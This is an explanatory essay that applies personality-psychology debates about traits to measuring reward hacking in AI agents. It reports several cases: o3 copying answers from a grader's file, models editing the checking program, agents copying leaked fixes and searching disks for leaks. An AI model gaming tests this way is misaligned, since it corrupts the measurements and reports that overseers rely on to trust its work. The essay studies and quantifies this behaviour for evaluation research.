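# Averages and if-then patterns as evidence of traits in AI agents

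## The question and the ideas it needs

In personality psychology, a trait is a lasting disposition that distinguishes one individual from others. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. For example, a fragile glass breaks when struck, and an irritable man snaps when interrupted. Psychologists cannot observe traits directly, so they infer them from behaviour. For about a century they have argued over which behaviour counts as evidence, because people often act quite differently from one setting to the next.

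AI agents now raise the same difficulty. Some learn in training to cheat on the tests used to score them, and such an agent may cheat on nearly every attempt at one kind of task and never on another. The question is whether this pattern is a fact about the agent or only about the task.

### Gaming a task

An AI agent consists of a language model, which only takes in and returns text, and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), which calls the scaffold a "harness", describes how the two work together. The scaffold sends the model a task, and the model replies with a request, such as to open a file or run a command. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the record of the exchange and sends the updated record back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a request. A run is one such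 attempt at a task.

An agent games a task when it scores well on the task's measure by means that defeat the task's purpose. Researchers also call this reward hacking or specification gaming. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, a 50-megabyte log from a software service and asked for the identifiers of the entries that met certain conditions. An agent that does the task honestly needs about eight tool calls to read the log with a short program, filter it, remove the duplicates and write out the list. In one run, o3 used only two tool calls. It listed the contents of the task folder, found a file that the instructions hadn't mentioned, and copied the identifiers from it. The file was part of the grader's own data and contained the answers.

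The copied answers were correct, so Thaman could not have detected the shortcut from the score alone. Thaman caught it only because the test software recorded every file the agent read. When Thaman removed the grader's folder, the same agent worked through the log honestly.

Nothing here requires a view about what the agent meant to do. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count an action as gaming if the model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly holds that cheating spoils a measurement because it breaches the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. Leaving the agent's intent out is useful because the written reasoning in these runs seldom reads as an admission of cheating. In a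 typical passage from Thaman's collection, the agent treats the grader's folder as a convenient index and opening it as a way to save time.

Gaming can make a measurement unreliable. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when gamed runs were counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes. METR considered neither figure robust.

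### How training makes it a habit

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes attempts like the high-reward ones more likely. For coding tasks, the reward usually depends on whether a set of tests passes. Gui points out that training reinforces a trick that passes the tests just as it would reinforce a real solution.

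Developers have seen this start to happen. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training one model on several kinds of agent task at once, describes an early run in which the model could recover finished code from caches and leftover build files. Such copying occurred in 12.33% of all attempts at one group of programming tasks but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward, so an attempt with copying was about five times as likely to earn a reward as one without. The difficulty of the tasks probably explains much of the gap. In a first screening, the model had failed all eight tries at roughly 83% of them. The developers found and removed the leaks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), another technical report, describes a similar problem in bug-repair tasks, where agents obtained the fix a project had already published and built their own patch from it.

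Training can only reinforce what a model already does at least occasionally. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Countdown-Code*. They gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the program that checks the answer in another, and let them edit both. A model could solve the puzzle or cheat by changing the puzzle or the checker. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. In another test, they trained models before reinforcement learning on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. These models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began. By the end, one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated on 96% of the test puzzles, while another, Llama3.1-8B, stayed near zero throughout.

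The effect also appears outside puzzles built for the purpose. In four pairs of openly available models, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that the version trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks gamed the tests between 32% and 170% more often than its predecessor. These tests came after training, when the models could receive no reward. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) states explicitly that because a model gets no reward for gaming an outside evaluation, such gaming is evidence of something the model learned earlier and carried over.

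Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, calls it "almost tautologically true" that successful cheating in training strengthens the tendency to cheat. But that tendency could be narrow or broad. A run that copies answers from a grader's folder is an example both of opening that particular folder and of getting a score by any available means. The reward goes to the run as a whole and is the same under either description. If training strengthens only the narrow behaviour, the result is a context-gated habit, a learned behaviour that appears only when some feature of the context, called its trigger, is present.

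### Two agents with the same average

Here, a situation is a kind of circumstance that can recur, such as a task whose scoring script the agent can read. An occasion is one occurrence of a situation, which for an agent is one run. An agent's gaming rate is the share of runs in which it games the task.

Now imagine two agents and five situations. In the first situation the agent can read the scoring script. The other four hide the script and differ from each other in the work they ask for. (Hiding the script does not make gaming impossible. An agent can still invent the output of a step it skipped, or write code that handles only the examples in front of it.)

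| | Script readable | Second situation | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Agent B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Suppose a tester picks one of the five situations at random and runs each agent in it once. Each agent will game with probability 0.2, Agent A because it games at that rate in every situation, and Agent B because that is the chance of the tester picking the readable script. One run is not enough to tell them apart. Even a million runs are not enough if the tester picks a new situation at random each time and records only whether the agent gamed. Each run then has an independent 0.2 chance of gaming for either agent, so the two records have the same statistics.

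A tester can tell the two agents apart by repeating situations. Suppose the tester picks a situation at random and runs the agent in it twice. Agent A will game exactly one of the two runs with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.32. Agent B always games both runs or neither, so a single pair with exactly one gamed run rules out Agent B.

Real systems are less regular than Agent B, though perhaps not by much. METR found that an early version of o3 ended up gaming every run of one research-engineering task, but only 0.7% of runs on a separate suite of software tasks. METR suspected that the gap arose because the model could see the scoring code in the first case, but could not rule out differences in task difficulty or scaffold.

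### Repeating a situation and changing it

Psychologists usually compare many individuals, and their standard tool for this is the correlation, a number between −1 and 1. To correlate gaming in two situations across a group of agents, a researcher lists each agent's rate in one situation beside its rate in the other. The correlation is positive if agents that game more than the rest in one situation also tend to game more than the rest in the other, and at 1 the two columns rise and fall in exact proportion. Near 0, an agent's standing in one situation doesn't help predict its standing in the other, at least not with a straight line. A negative value means that agents high in one column tend to be low in the other. The correlation is the covariance of the two columns, which is the average product of each agent's differences from the two group means, divided by the product of the columns'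 standard deviations.

Cross-situational consistency is the degree to which individuals keep their rank on a behaviour from one situation to another. Temporal stability is the degree to which they keep their rank when the same situation recurs. Measurements of the two may not agree.

Behavior can be perfectly stable over time without being consistent across situations. Suppose five agents are built like Agent B, except that each has a different one of the five situations as its trigger. If they all run this month and again next month, every agent does exactly what it did before, so the correlation between the two months is 1 in every situation. But the correlation between any two different situations is −0.25. In each situation, one agent has a rate of 1 and the other four have a rate of 0, and it is a different agent each time. The rates in each situation therefore have a mean of 0.2 and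 a variance of 0.16, and the covariance between any two situations is −0.04, which makes the correlation −0.04 / 0.16 = −0.25. Someone who saw only that figure would probably conclude that these agents had no lasting tendencies, although each one is completely predictable. Their averages would not help, since all five are 20%.

### The dispute in psychology and its three answers

Psychologists met this problem in the 1920s. In *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, Mischel (2004) recounts how researchers, beginning with Hartshorne and May's 1928 studies of conscientiousness in schoolchildren, expected individuals to keep their rank from one situation to the next but repeatedly found less consistency than they expected. Theodore Newcomb kept daily records of how outgoing 51 boys were in 21 situations at a summer camp and found an average correlation across situations of about 0.14.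 Later studies produced similar figures, and when Walter Mischel reviewed the field in 1968, many colleagues read his book as an attack on the idea of personality. Psychologists came to agree that the correlations were low, but not on what they showed. Many treated the variation as noise and measurement error and averaged across situations to remove it, as Seymour Epstein did in studies from 1979 on. Mischel, later joined by Yuichi Shoda, suspected that part of the variation was itself stable, and looked for it at another summer camp. Mischel gives the example of two people with the same average level of aggression, one of whom bullies those below him and is friendly to those above, while the other does the reverse.

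The same disagreement applies to gaming. Epstein holds that a trait shows in an individual's average behavior over many situations, and by that measure Agents A and B are equally prone to gaming. Mischel and Shoda hold that a trait also shows in an if-then signature, an individual's lasting pattern of behaving differently in different situations. By that measure, the two agents would have very different characters. A third position is that a habit like Agent B's, however reliably it recurs, depends on too narrow a context to be a trait.

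### What turns on the answer

A clean test record may not show how an agent behaves in situations the test left out. Suppose a tester runs an agent thirty times in the four situations with a hidden script and sees no gaming. Agent A would produce that record with probability 0.8 to the thirtieth power, about one in 800, so the tester can nearly rule it out. But Agent B would produce that record every time, and so would an agent that never games anything. Thirty more runs of the same kind would not distinguish those two, but a single run with a readable script would. NIST treats this as a matter of "external validity", which is whether a result generalises beyond the study that produced it. Thaman reports that models with no observed gaming on the standard version of a task gamed some of the harder versions, and warns that low rates of gaming on easy tests are a poor basis for trusting models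 with harder work.

How widely an agent's habit applies also affects what its developers need to fix. If the habit is confined to readable scripts, they can hide the scripts, much as removing one folder was enough to get honest work out of o3. If the habit is wider, repairing the task removes one opportunity but doesn't change the model. Gui ran nine coding models in an environment cleared of leaked answers, and nearly all of them still looked for leaks, some by searching the whole disk. Gui had picked tasks hard enough to provoke this, so the result doesn't measure how common the behaviour is in ordinary use. It does show that such a habit can persist after the task is repaired, in which case developers have to work on the model and its training.

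## The view that a trait is a stable average

### One act as one test item

Seymour Epstein, a psychologist at the University of Massachusetts, defended traits by comparing the measurement of behaviour to a school test. A teacher tests a pupil's arithmetic with several sums, because the pupil might slip on or guess any one of them, and even a good sum covers only a small part of arithmetic. Epstein thought psychologists had been relying on the equivalent of a single sum. They correlated what people did on one occasion with what the same people did on another, and took the low correlation as evidence against traits.

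Epstein argues that single acts are "too unreliable and too narrow in scope" to measure anything as broad as a trait. They are unreliable because passing circumstances, such as a noisy room or a bad night's sleep, affect them. Averaging over repetitions of the same situation corrects for this, but the measure is still too narrow. A hundred records of someone's punctuality at lectures, for example, cover only lectures. For a broader measure, a researcher has to average over different situations as well.

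Psychologists call such averaging aggregation. Epstein wanted it to recover what people already rely on in ordinary talk when they call a woman honest, which tells the listener something useful about her behaviour without a list of situations. The textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate* makes the similar point that someone choosing a roommate or an employee mostly wants to know how that person will act over the long term.

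Epstein thought that situations strongly affect behaviour. In *Lo que he aprendido tras 40 años de investigación en personalidad* (2002), the Spanish version of a 1997 essay, he recalls studying fear in sport parachutists, whose reactions were so regular that statistical analysis often seemed superfluous. He and his colleagues then built a laboratory version in which the threat of an electric shock replaced the jump. The pattern did not reappear, and the results were less reliable. Epstein's explanation was that behaviour depends so much on the situation that incidental details of a laboratory can produce findings that hold nowhere else. If situations affect behaviour that much, a researcher needs to observe a person in many of them to see what the person contributes.

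### The 1979 studies

Epstein tested the idea in four studies published in 1979, which Krahé (1992) summarises in *Personality and Social Psychology*. In the first, people rated their own emotions for a month. For six pleasant emotions, such as feeling happy or calm, the ratings on the first day correlated 0.36 with those on the second. Epstein then averaged each person's odd-numbered days and even-numbered days separately, and the two sets correlated 0.88. Correlations between single days ranged from −0.04 for self-punishment to 0.81 for the discharge of tension. Correlations between the averages mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.90.

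The effect did not depend on self-report, where people might simply repeat a fixed idea of what they are like. In the second study, a peer recorded each person's impulsive and sociable behaviour for 14 days. The third study used objective records over 12 days, including heart rate and whether a student borrowed a pencil from the tutor. In both, the correlations rose as Epstein averaged over more days. In the fourth, behaviour averaged over 14 days also correlated substantially with a separate measure, scores on standard personality questionnaires.

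The averages were steadier for some people than for others. When Epstein computed reliability for each person separately, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.95 for pleasant emotions. Krahé concludes that aggregation is necessary for finding stable behaviour but does not guarantee that a given person will show it.

All four studies averaged over days. A person's odd and even days contain similar lectures, meals and evenings with friends. These correlations are therefore good evidence of stability over time, but much weaker evidence that people keep their rank when the kind of situation changes.

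### How averaging raises a correlation

The rise from 0.36 to 0.88 is close to what simple arithmetic predicts. Suppose that each individual's score in a situation has two parts. One is a personal level, which is the same in every situation. The other is a deviation, which is unrelated both to the personal level and to the deviations in other situations. Let T be the variance of the personal levels across the group and E the variance of the deviations. Any two situations have only the personal level in common, so the covariance between them is T. The variance of the scores in each is T + E. The correlation between two single situations is therefore

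r = T / (T + E).

Now average each individual's scores over k situations, and separately over another k. The personal level is unchanged by averaging, so the covariance between the two averages is still T. The deviations partly cancel, and the variance of their average is only E/k. The correlation between the two averages is

R = T / (T + E/k).

Dividing the top and bottom by T + E turns T into r and E into 1 − r. Multiplying both by k then gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

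R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

For Epstein's pleasant emotions, r is 0.36 and each average covers about 15 days, so the formula gives 0.89. Epstein found 0.88.

| Correlation between single situations | Situations in each average | Correlation between averages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 0.71 |
| 0.20 | 30 | 0.88 |
| 0.14 (Newcomb's camp) | 21 | 0.77 |

According to Mischel, the average correlation of 0.14 in Theodore Newcomb's summer camp study shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to leave the study of personality for social psychology. But if the formula's assumptions held, the boys' averages over those 21 situations would correlate about 0.77 with their averages over another 21 of the same sort. A camp leader could then have ranked the boys by outgoingness over a whole summer and expected much the same ranking the next time.

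The formula depends on three assumptions, though. It treats every pair of situations as equally correlated, while the most common value among Newcomb's correlations was about zero. It also requires the new situations to come from the same pool as the old ones, so runs with a hidden scoring script cannot support a forecast about runs with a readable one. Finally, it needs individuals to differ in their personal levels. The five agents with five different triggers all have the same average, so there is nothing to correlate. In their case r is −0.25 and k is 5, which makes the formula's denominator zero.

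Averaging also does little to help predict a single act. Under the same assumptions, the correlation between an individual's long-run average and one new act cannot exceed the square root of r. When r is 0.2, this limit is about 0.45, no matter how long the record is. Measured values are often lower. *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* gives 0.21 as a typical correlation between a person's extraversion score and a single report of how extraverted they are being.

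When an AI agent either games a run or doesn't, r can be very small. Suppose half the agents in a group game 10% of their runs and half game 30%, whatever the task. The variance of the rates is 0.01 and the variance of a single run's outcome is 0.16, so two single runs correlate at only about 0.06. Comparing single runs would therefore show almost no sign that the agents differ. With 30 runs in each average the correlation rises to 0.67, and with 100 it rises to 0.87, although the agents' gaming rates have not changed.

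### The objection from Carleton College

In 1982 Walter Mischel and Philip Peake tested whether aggregation raises cross-situational consistency, using a study of students at Carleton College. As Mischel describes it, undergraduates named the behaviours that counted as conscientious or friendly at the college. The researchers then observed these behaviours repeatedly through a semester in several settings, including classrooms, dormitories and the library. Averaging over occasions clearly raised temporal stability. It raised cross-situational consistency much less, and that consistency remained modest.

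One would expect this if the students, like the five agents with different triggers, consistently behaved differently in different situations. More observations would then give stronger evidence of each student's habits, but would not make the students' ranks more similar across situations.

Averaging over situations as well would produce a steadier overall score, but Mischel and Peake also objected to this because it would erase the distinctions each student made between situations. They regarded those distinctions as part of the student's personality.

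Epstein replied in *The stability of confusion* (1983). His general position on aggregation is compatible with the Carleton result. He holds that averaging makes a measure more reliable and fixes the range over which a finding generalises. On this view, an average over occasions supports claims about further occasions of the same kind, and only an average over situations supports claims about further situations. A low correlation between behaviour in the library and in the dormitory is then no more surprising than a low correlation between two questions on a test. Other psychologists disputed the Carleton figures after reanalysing the data and finding substantially more consistency.

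Epstein answers by defending the average as a measure of a broad tendency. This does not rebut the complaint that averaging discards information, which Epstein partly concedes. He warns that inappropriate aggregation can lose information and even make a measure less reliable and less valid.

Adding more data can make an average a worse measure of a trait. If situations correlate 0.2 with one another, the averages of two separate sets of ten situations correlate 0.71. Suppose each set then gains ten situations in which people vary just as much, but for reasons unrelated to the trait or to each other. The correlation between the averages falls to 0.53, because the added situations contribute only noise.

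A researcher has to decide which acts belong in the average. In a 1980 study of dominance, which Krahé describes, David Buss and Kenneth Craik collected 100 dominant acts and asked 79 judges how typical each one was. A new group then reported how often they had performed each act and took two standard questionnaires on dominance. The questionnaires correlated only about 0.10 to 0.20 with single acts, but between 0.31 and 0.67 with a total over the 25 most typical acts. The correlations fell as the acts became less typical. The study's main weakness is that people reported their own past behaviour from memory.

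Buss and Craik also made a stronger claim than Epstein about what a trait is. For them, calling someone dominant only summarises how often that person has acted dominantly so far. On this view, the trait is just the average, and anyone who forecasts from it is assuming that past behaviour will continue. An agent would therefore have a gaming trait once it had gamed often enough, regardless of what inside it produces the behaviour.

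In 1982, Thomas Monson and colleagues argued that an average over many situations might predict well only because it is likely to include at least one situation in which the trait matters. They showed that once a set contained one such situation, adding others did not strengthen the link between trait and behaviour. They thought psychologists would do better to find out which situations those are. Similarly, a gaming rate over fifty tasks might separate agents very well only because they behave differently on one of the tasks.

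### Measuring people at random moments

Much of this dispute concerned behaviour that researchers had chosen to observe. In *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, Diener and Larsen (1984) sampled ordinary life instead. For six weeks, 42 students at the University of Illinois carried watches with alarms that went off at two random times a day. Each time, they rated their feelings and current behaviour and noted what they were doing and whether they were with other people. The study collected reports from 3,512 occasions.

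Diener and Larsen averaged each student's reports from social situations and, separately, those from time alone, then correlated the two averages across students. They also estimated the correlation between single reports, using the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse for stability and a related formula for consistency. These estimates, like the figures in the middle column, are corrected for unreliable measurement.

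| Response | Averages, social situations against time alone | Single occasions, social against alone |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Negative feelings | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Positive feelings | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Physical activity | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Wanting company | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The results for feelings such as happiness support Epstein's view. Single moments reveal almost nothing about who is generally happier, but averages reveal a good deal. The last row is much harder to reconcile with that view. Students' odd-day and even-day averages for wanting company correlated 0.74 in social situations and 0.75 when they were alone, so their levels were fairly steady within each situation. But their levels in company were almost unrelated to their levels alone, even though each average covered about 20 occasions.

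Ratings that were more stable over time still tended to be more consistent across situations, with a correlation of 0.81 between the two measures for 32 ratings. Mischel had argued that behaviour is stable over time because the rewards in each situation stay the same, while people distinguish sharply between situations with different rewards. Diener and Larsen thought this could not be the whole explanation. If the environment alone kept behaviour stable, they saw no reason why the most stable responses should also be the most consistent across situations.

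Some students in the study were also generally more consistent than others. Students whose ratings changed little between work and leisure also tended to give similar ratings in company and in solitude, and this held to some degree for every response measured. A group correlation can hide these differences, because the same figure might come from a group in which everyone is moderately consistent or from one that mixes very consistent people with very changeable ones.

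Diener and Larsen also warn against comparing correlations that rest on different amounts of data. A correlation of 0.8 from fifty occasions may reflect a weaker tendency than one of 0.5 from five. Solving the Spearman-Brown formula for r gives R / (k − (k − 1)R), so the correlations for single occasions are about 0.07 and 0.17. Anyone comparing two gaming evaluations with different numbers of runs would need the same correction.

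### A trait as a distribution

William Fleeson, a psychologist at Wake Forest University, combined the unstable moments and the stable averages in a single account. He defines a trait as the whole distribution of a person's momentary behaviour. To measure this distribution, researchers ask people to carry a handheld device for a few weeks and rate their current behaviour several times a day. They rate their extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect from 1 to 7. Counting how often someone acts at each level gives a curve with a centre and a spread.

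*Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) reports that a typical person's behaviour varied from moment to moment about as much as their emotions did, and by more than people's averages differed from one another. The same person can be quiet in a seminar and loud at a party on the same day. But people's averages were stable, correlating about 0.9 between one week and another.

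The balance between the two kinds of variation differs between studies. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* reports intraclass correlations between 0.48 for extraversion and 0.58 for agreeableness, so about half of the variation was between people. An intraclass correlation can serve as r in the Spearman-Brown formula, and if r is 0.48, averages over ten moments would correlate at about 0.90. The high weekly correlations are therefore possible even if people are not especially steady from one moment to the next.

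Fleeson concluded from these results that both sides of the old dispute were right. He argued that psychologists should use traits to predict how someone acts on the whole, and study reactions to situations to predict what the person will do at a given moment. He added that people differ reliably in how much their behavior varies, so variability might itself be a trait.

A person's weekly averages may be stable because the person's weeks are much the same. Someone who spends most evenings at parties will look extraverted, and anyone else living that life might look equally so. Fleeson and Law (2015), in *Trait enactments as density distributions*, tested this by bringing 97 people into a laboratory for 20 one-hour sessions each. The researchers controlled the settings, and 183 observers rated what the participants did. The centres and other features of the distributions still correlated at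 about 0.80, so the participants' choice of surroundings could not explain the consistency. Most of the variation in the observers' ratings was also within people, so the participants had not merely imagined how changeable they were.

Testers of AI agents can control for this more easily, because they can give every agent the same tasks. But Fleeson's distributions add less information beyond the average for gaming than for extraversion. Extraversion comes in degrees, so two people with the same average can have very different spreads. An agent either games a run or doesn't, so the share of gamed runs determines the whole distribution. Agents A and B have the same average, so they also have the same distribution.

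A tester could instead record a gaming rate for each situation and look at how those rates are distributed. That would distinguish Agent A from Agent B, but not two agents that each game in just one situation, if the situations are different, because a distribution doesn't show which situation each rate came from.

### One number for a model's propensity

Another weakness of raw gaming rates is that they depend on the mixture of tasks. If half the tasks exposed the scoring script instead of one in five, Agent B's rate would rise from 20% to 50%, even though the agent had not changed. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of existing tests for bias and similar tendencies in language models. Its alternative still assumes one stable level per trait but accounts for what each task demands.

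They start from item response theory, a method that psychologists use to score ability tests. It gives each test taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and the probability of a correct answer is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The number a sets how steeply the curve rises. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half, and more ability always helps.

A propensity, their word for a systematic tendency in behaviour, doesn't work that way, because a model can have too much of it as well as too little. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average, the second option pays the most, at $15. A reckless model takes the $500 gamble and an overcautious one takes the $10. Each task therefore has an ideal band of propensity, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and the success curve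 is the product of a rising part and a falling part:

P = A × σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)).

The constants A and a′ make the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band and roughly one half at its edges. If h is half the width of the band, a′ is a + e^(1/h) − 1 and A is 1/σ(a′h)². Without these constants, a narrow band would make even a perfectly balanced model look likely to fail.

For the choice of gambles, the band of risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. If a is 1, a model at −1 is certain to succeed, a model at the upper limit of 1 succeeds about 54% of the time, and a model at 3 succeeds about 4% of the time. Removing the upper limit turns the curve back into the ordinary ability curve.

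To measure a model, a researcher gives it many tasks with known bands, records its successes and failures, and finds the value of θ that makes that record most probable. This is a more careful summary than a plain average because a single value of θ can account for choices that look inconsistent. For example, a model with a slight preference for red will fail when a red pot holds $100 and a blue one $101, but succeed when the blue one holds $200.

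### Why it needs no population

A correlation between situations requires a group, because it compares how individuals rank against one another in each situation. Item response theory usually requires one too. Psychologists estimate a question's difficulty from how many people get it wrong, and estimate those people's abilities at the same time, so adding people to the group can change the scale.

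Romero-Alvarado and colleagues get the bands from the tasks themselves. They wrote a rubric for each propensity, with examples and levels from −3 to 3, and had the language model GPT-4.1 use it to assign each task's limits. Because the limits are fixed in advance, θ is the only unknown, and one model's answers are enough to estimate it. This is practical for AI because a model will answer hundreds of questions, which most people won't. But the estimate depends on the rubric and on GPT-4.1's annotations. If GPT-4.1 misjudges what a task demands, the method has no built-in comparison with other test takers that would reveal the mistake.

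The researchers tried this on twelve language models and four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, which is the habit of giving opinions beyond one's knowledge. They used about 250 multiple-choice questions for each propensity and instructed the models to adopt it at seven levels, from one extreme to the other. The measured level usually followed the instructed level closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more, but for the model Nemo the correlation on introversion was only 0.12. Without any instruction, Llama 3.2 was strongly risk-seeking, at −2.79.

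Following instructions is a fairly easy test, because the prompts named the tendencies that the questions were written to detect. Predicting performance on other tasks is harder. The researchers trained a classifier to predict which questions a model would get right, first from 18 ratings of the abilities each question required, then from those ratings plus ratings of the question's propensity demands. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5. On 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text, adding the propensity ratings usually raised the AUROC by 0.02 or 0.03.

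The next test used six existing benchmarks that were not designed to measure propensities. When the classifier had trained on questions from all six, the propensity ratings added only 0.0015. When it had to predict results on a benchmark left out of training, they added 0.019 on average and helped for 10 of the 12 models. This gain is small, but it appears in unfamiliar situations, as a theory of traits would predict. However, the classifier used ratings of the questions and did not take a model's measured θ as an input. The result is therefore better evidence that propensity demands matter than that a θ measured in one setting applies in another.

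*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 28 propensities, from risk aversion and conscientiousness to altruism and the desire for power. GPT-4o wrote the battery's 8,376 multiple-choice items. Each propensity appears in ten contexts, such as financial advice and cybersecurity, so a score averages over situations much as Epstein recommended. Another model checked the items by rating each one without seeing the band GPT-4o had intended. Its band matched the intended one exactly for 30.5% of items, and both limits were within one level for 83.2%. The paper does not measure any AI system's propensities, and gaming is not among the 28.

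Extending the method to gaming would mean ranking tasks on a scale by how tempting they are to game. An agent would work honestly on a task if its propensity to game were well below that task's limit, and game the task if its propensity were well above it. An agent could then game every task of one kind and none of another and still have a single, stable level of propensity. Agent B would fit if a readable script is the strongest temptation among the five situations. But the tasks would have to rank in the same order for every agent. If one agent always games when the script is readable and never when it is hidden, while another does the reverse, no single scale can describe both.

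## The view that a trait is a stable pattern across situations

### What an average leaves out

Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda thought that what provokes one person often calms another, so no single ranking of situations fits everyone. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (1995), they compare a person's average behaviour to a climate. It is useful to know that San Francisco is cooler and wetter than Los Angeles on average, but a meteorologist who studied only such averages would forecast the weather badly and learn little about the processes behind it. Mischel and Shoda accept that averages reveal real differences between people, but object to studying only averages.

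They want the pattern as well because the situations in which someone acts a certain way can be a clue to why they do. In one of their examples, a woman becomes irritated when she thinks people are ignoring her, and a man becomes irritated when people tell him personal stories. The two might be irritable equally often over a year, but in an office where people rarely talk, only she will be irritable, and in a chatty office, only he will. A colleague who knows the two patterns can predict this, and can also guess, though not be sure, that she wants attention and he wants to be left alone. *Situation-Behavior Profiles as a Locus of Consistency in Personality* calls such patterns only "potential windows" into what drives a person.

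In terms of the Spearman-Brown formula, Mischel and Shoda split each deviation from a person's level into a part that recurs whenever the same situation does and a part due to chance. An average over situations cannot show how large either part is.

### Separating the person from the situation

*Beyond trait models of self-criticism and self-compassion* (Zuroff, Clegg and colleagues, 2021) explains a standard way to separate these influences. The method starts with a table that has a row for each individual and a column for each situation. The row averages show how individuals differ overall, and the column averages show how each situation affects people in general. The predicted score for each cell is its row average plus its column average, minus the average of the whole table. The interaction between person and situation is the difference between the actual score and this prediction.

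Agents A and B both have a row average of 20%, so overall differences between the agents explain none of the variation. The column averages, 60% for the readable script and 10% for each of the other four situations, explain half of it. The other half is interaction. With a readable script, the prediction from the averages is 60% for both agents, but Agent B games 40 points more and Agent A 40 points less. In the group of five agents with five different triggers, every row and column average is 20%, so all of the variation is interaction.

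One table of observed scores can't show whether an interaction is lasting, because chance also produces differences in the cells. Researchers need a second table from other occasions to find out.

### The summer camp study

Mischel and Shoda's main evidence comes from a six-week summer camp that treated children aged 7 to 13 for behaviour problems, especially aggression and poor self-control. They and Jack Wright described the camp in a 1994 paper.

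The researchers first had to decide what counted as a situation. Earlier studies had mostly used places and activities, such as the dining hall, woodworking or an arithmetic test, which Mischel and Shoda call nominal situations. Even a very reliable finding about how a child behaves at woodworking doesn't help much to predict how the child behaves at lunch. The situation in the dining hall may also change from day to day, since a child might meet a friend there on Monday and a bully on Tuesday. The researchers wanted to use psychological situations instead, which they defined by features that matter to the people in them. Teasing, for example, can happen at lunch or at woodworking, and a child who reacts badly to it may do so in both places.

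To find these features, they asked children and staff to describe individual campers as fully as possible. They recorded the answers and picked out the conditions that people added of their own accord, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Two features ran through these conditions. One was whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant, and the other was whether it involved an adult or another child. The researchers then chose five situations that came up often and that an observer could recognise:

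- a peer teased, provoked or threatened the child
- an adult warned the child
- an adult punished the child with a "time out" from the group's activity
- a peer approached the child in a friendly way
- an adult praised the child

Observers followed each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded how the child responded whenever one of these situations arose. The researchers divided these occasions into two non-overlapping samples for each child. This gave them two profiles of each child for each kind of behaviour, with one score per situation in each profile.

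They then standardised the scores. They took a child's rate of, say, verbal aggression in one situation, subtracted the average rate for all the children in that situation, and divided the result by the standard deviation. A score of 0 is average for that situation, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above average. Finally, they measured each child's profile stability as the correlation between the child's two profiles.

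### Why standardising matters

Most children are presumably more aggressive when a peer teases them than when an adult praises them. A typical child's two raw profiles would therefore be similar, and so would the raw profiles of two different typical children. Standardising removes the effect that a situation has on all children.

Suppose that a child's standardised score in each situation is the sum of an overall level, a lasting departure from that level in that particular situation, and chance. The overall level has no effect on the correlation, because adding the same number to every point of a profile does not change its shape. The chance part differs between the two samples. If S is the variance of the lasting departures and N is the variance due to chance, profile stability will on average be roughly

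S / (S + N).

If people differed only in their averages, S would be zero. Some children would still have similar profiles by chance and others opposite ones, but the mean across all the children would be about zero. Mischel and Shoda tested the averaging view against this prediction.

In the group of five agents with different triggers, the gaming rate in each situation has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Suppose, for example, that Agent B is a little less regular in its second month, while the group's figures stay the same.

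| Agent B | Script readable | Second situation | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month, rate | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First month, standardised | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second month, rate | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Second month, standardised | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Both standardised profiles average 0, so their correlation is the sum of the products of matching scores, divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. The products add up to 3.75 and the sums of squares are 5 and 3, so profile stability is 3.75 / √15, or about 0.97.

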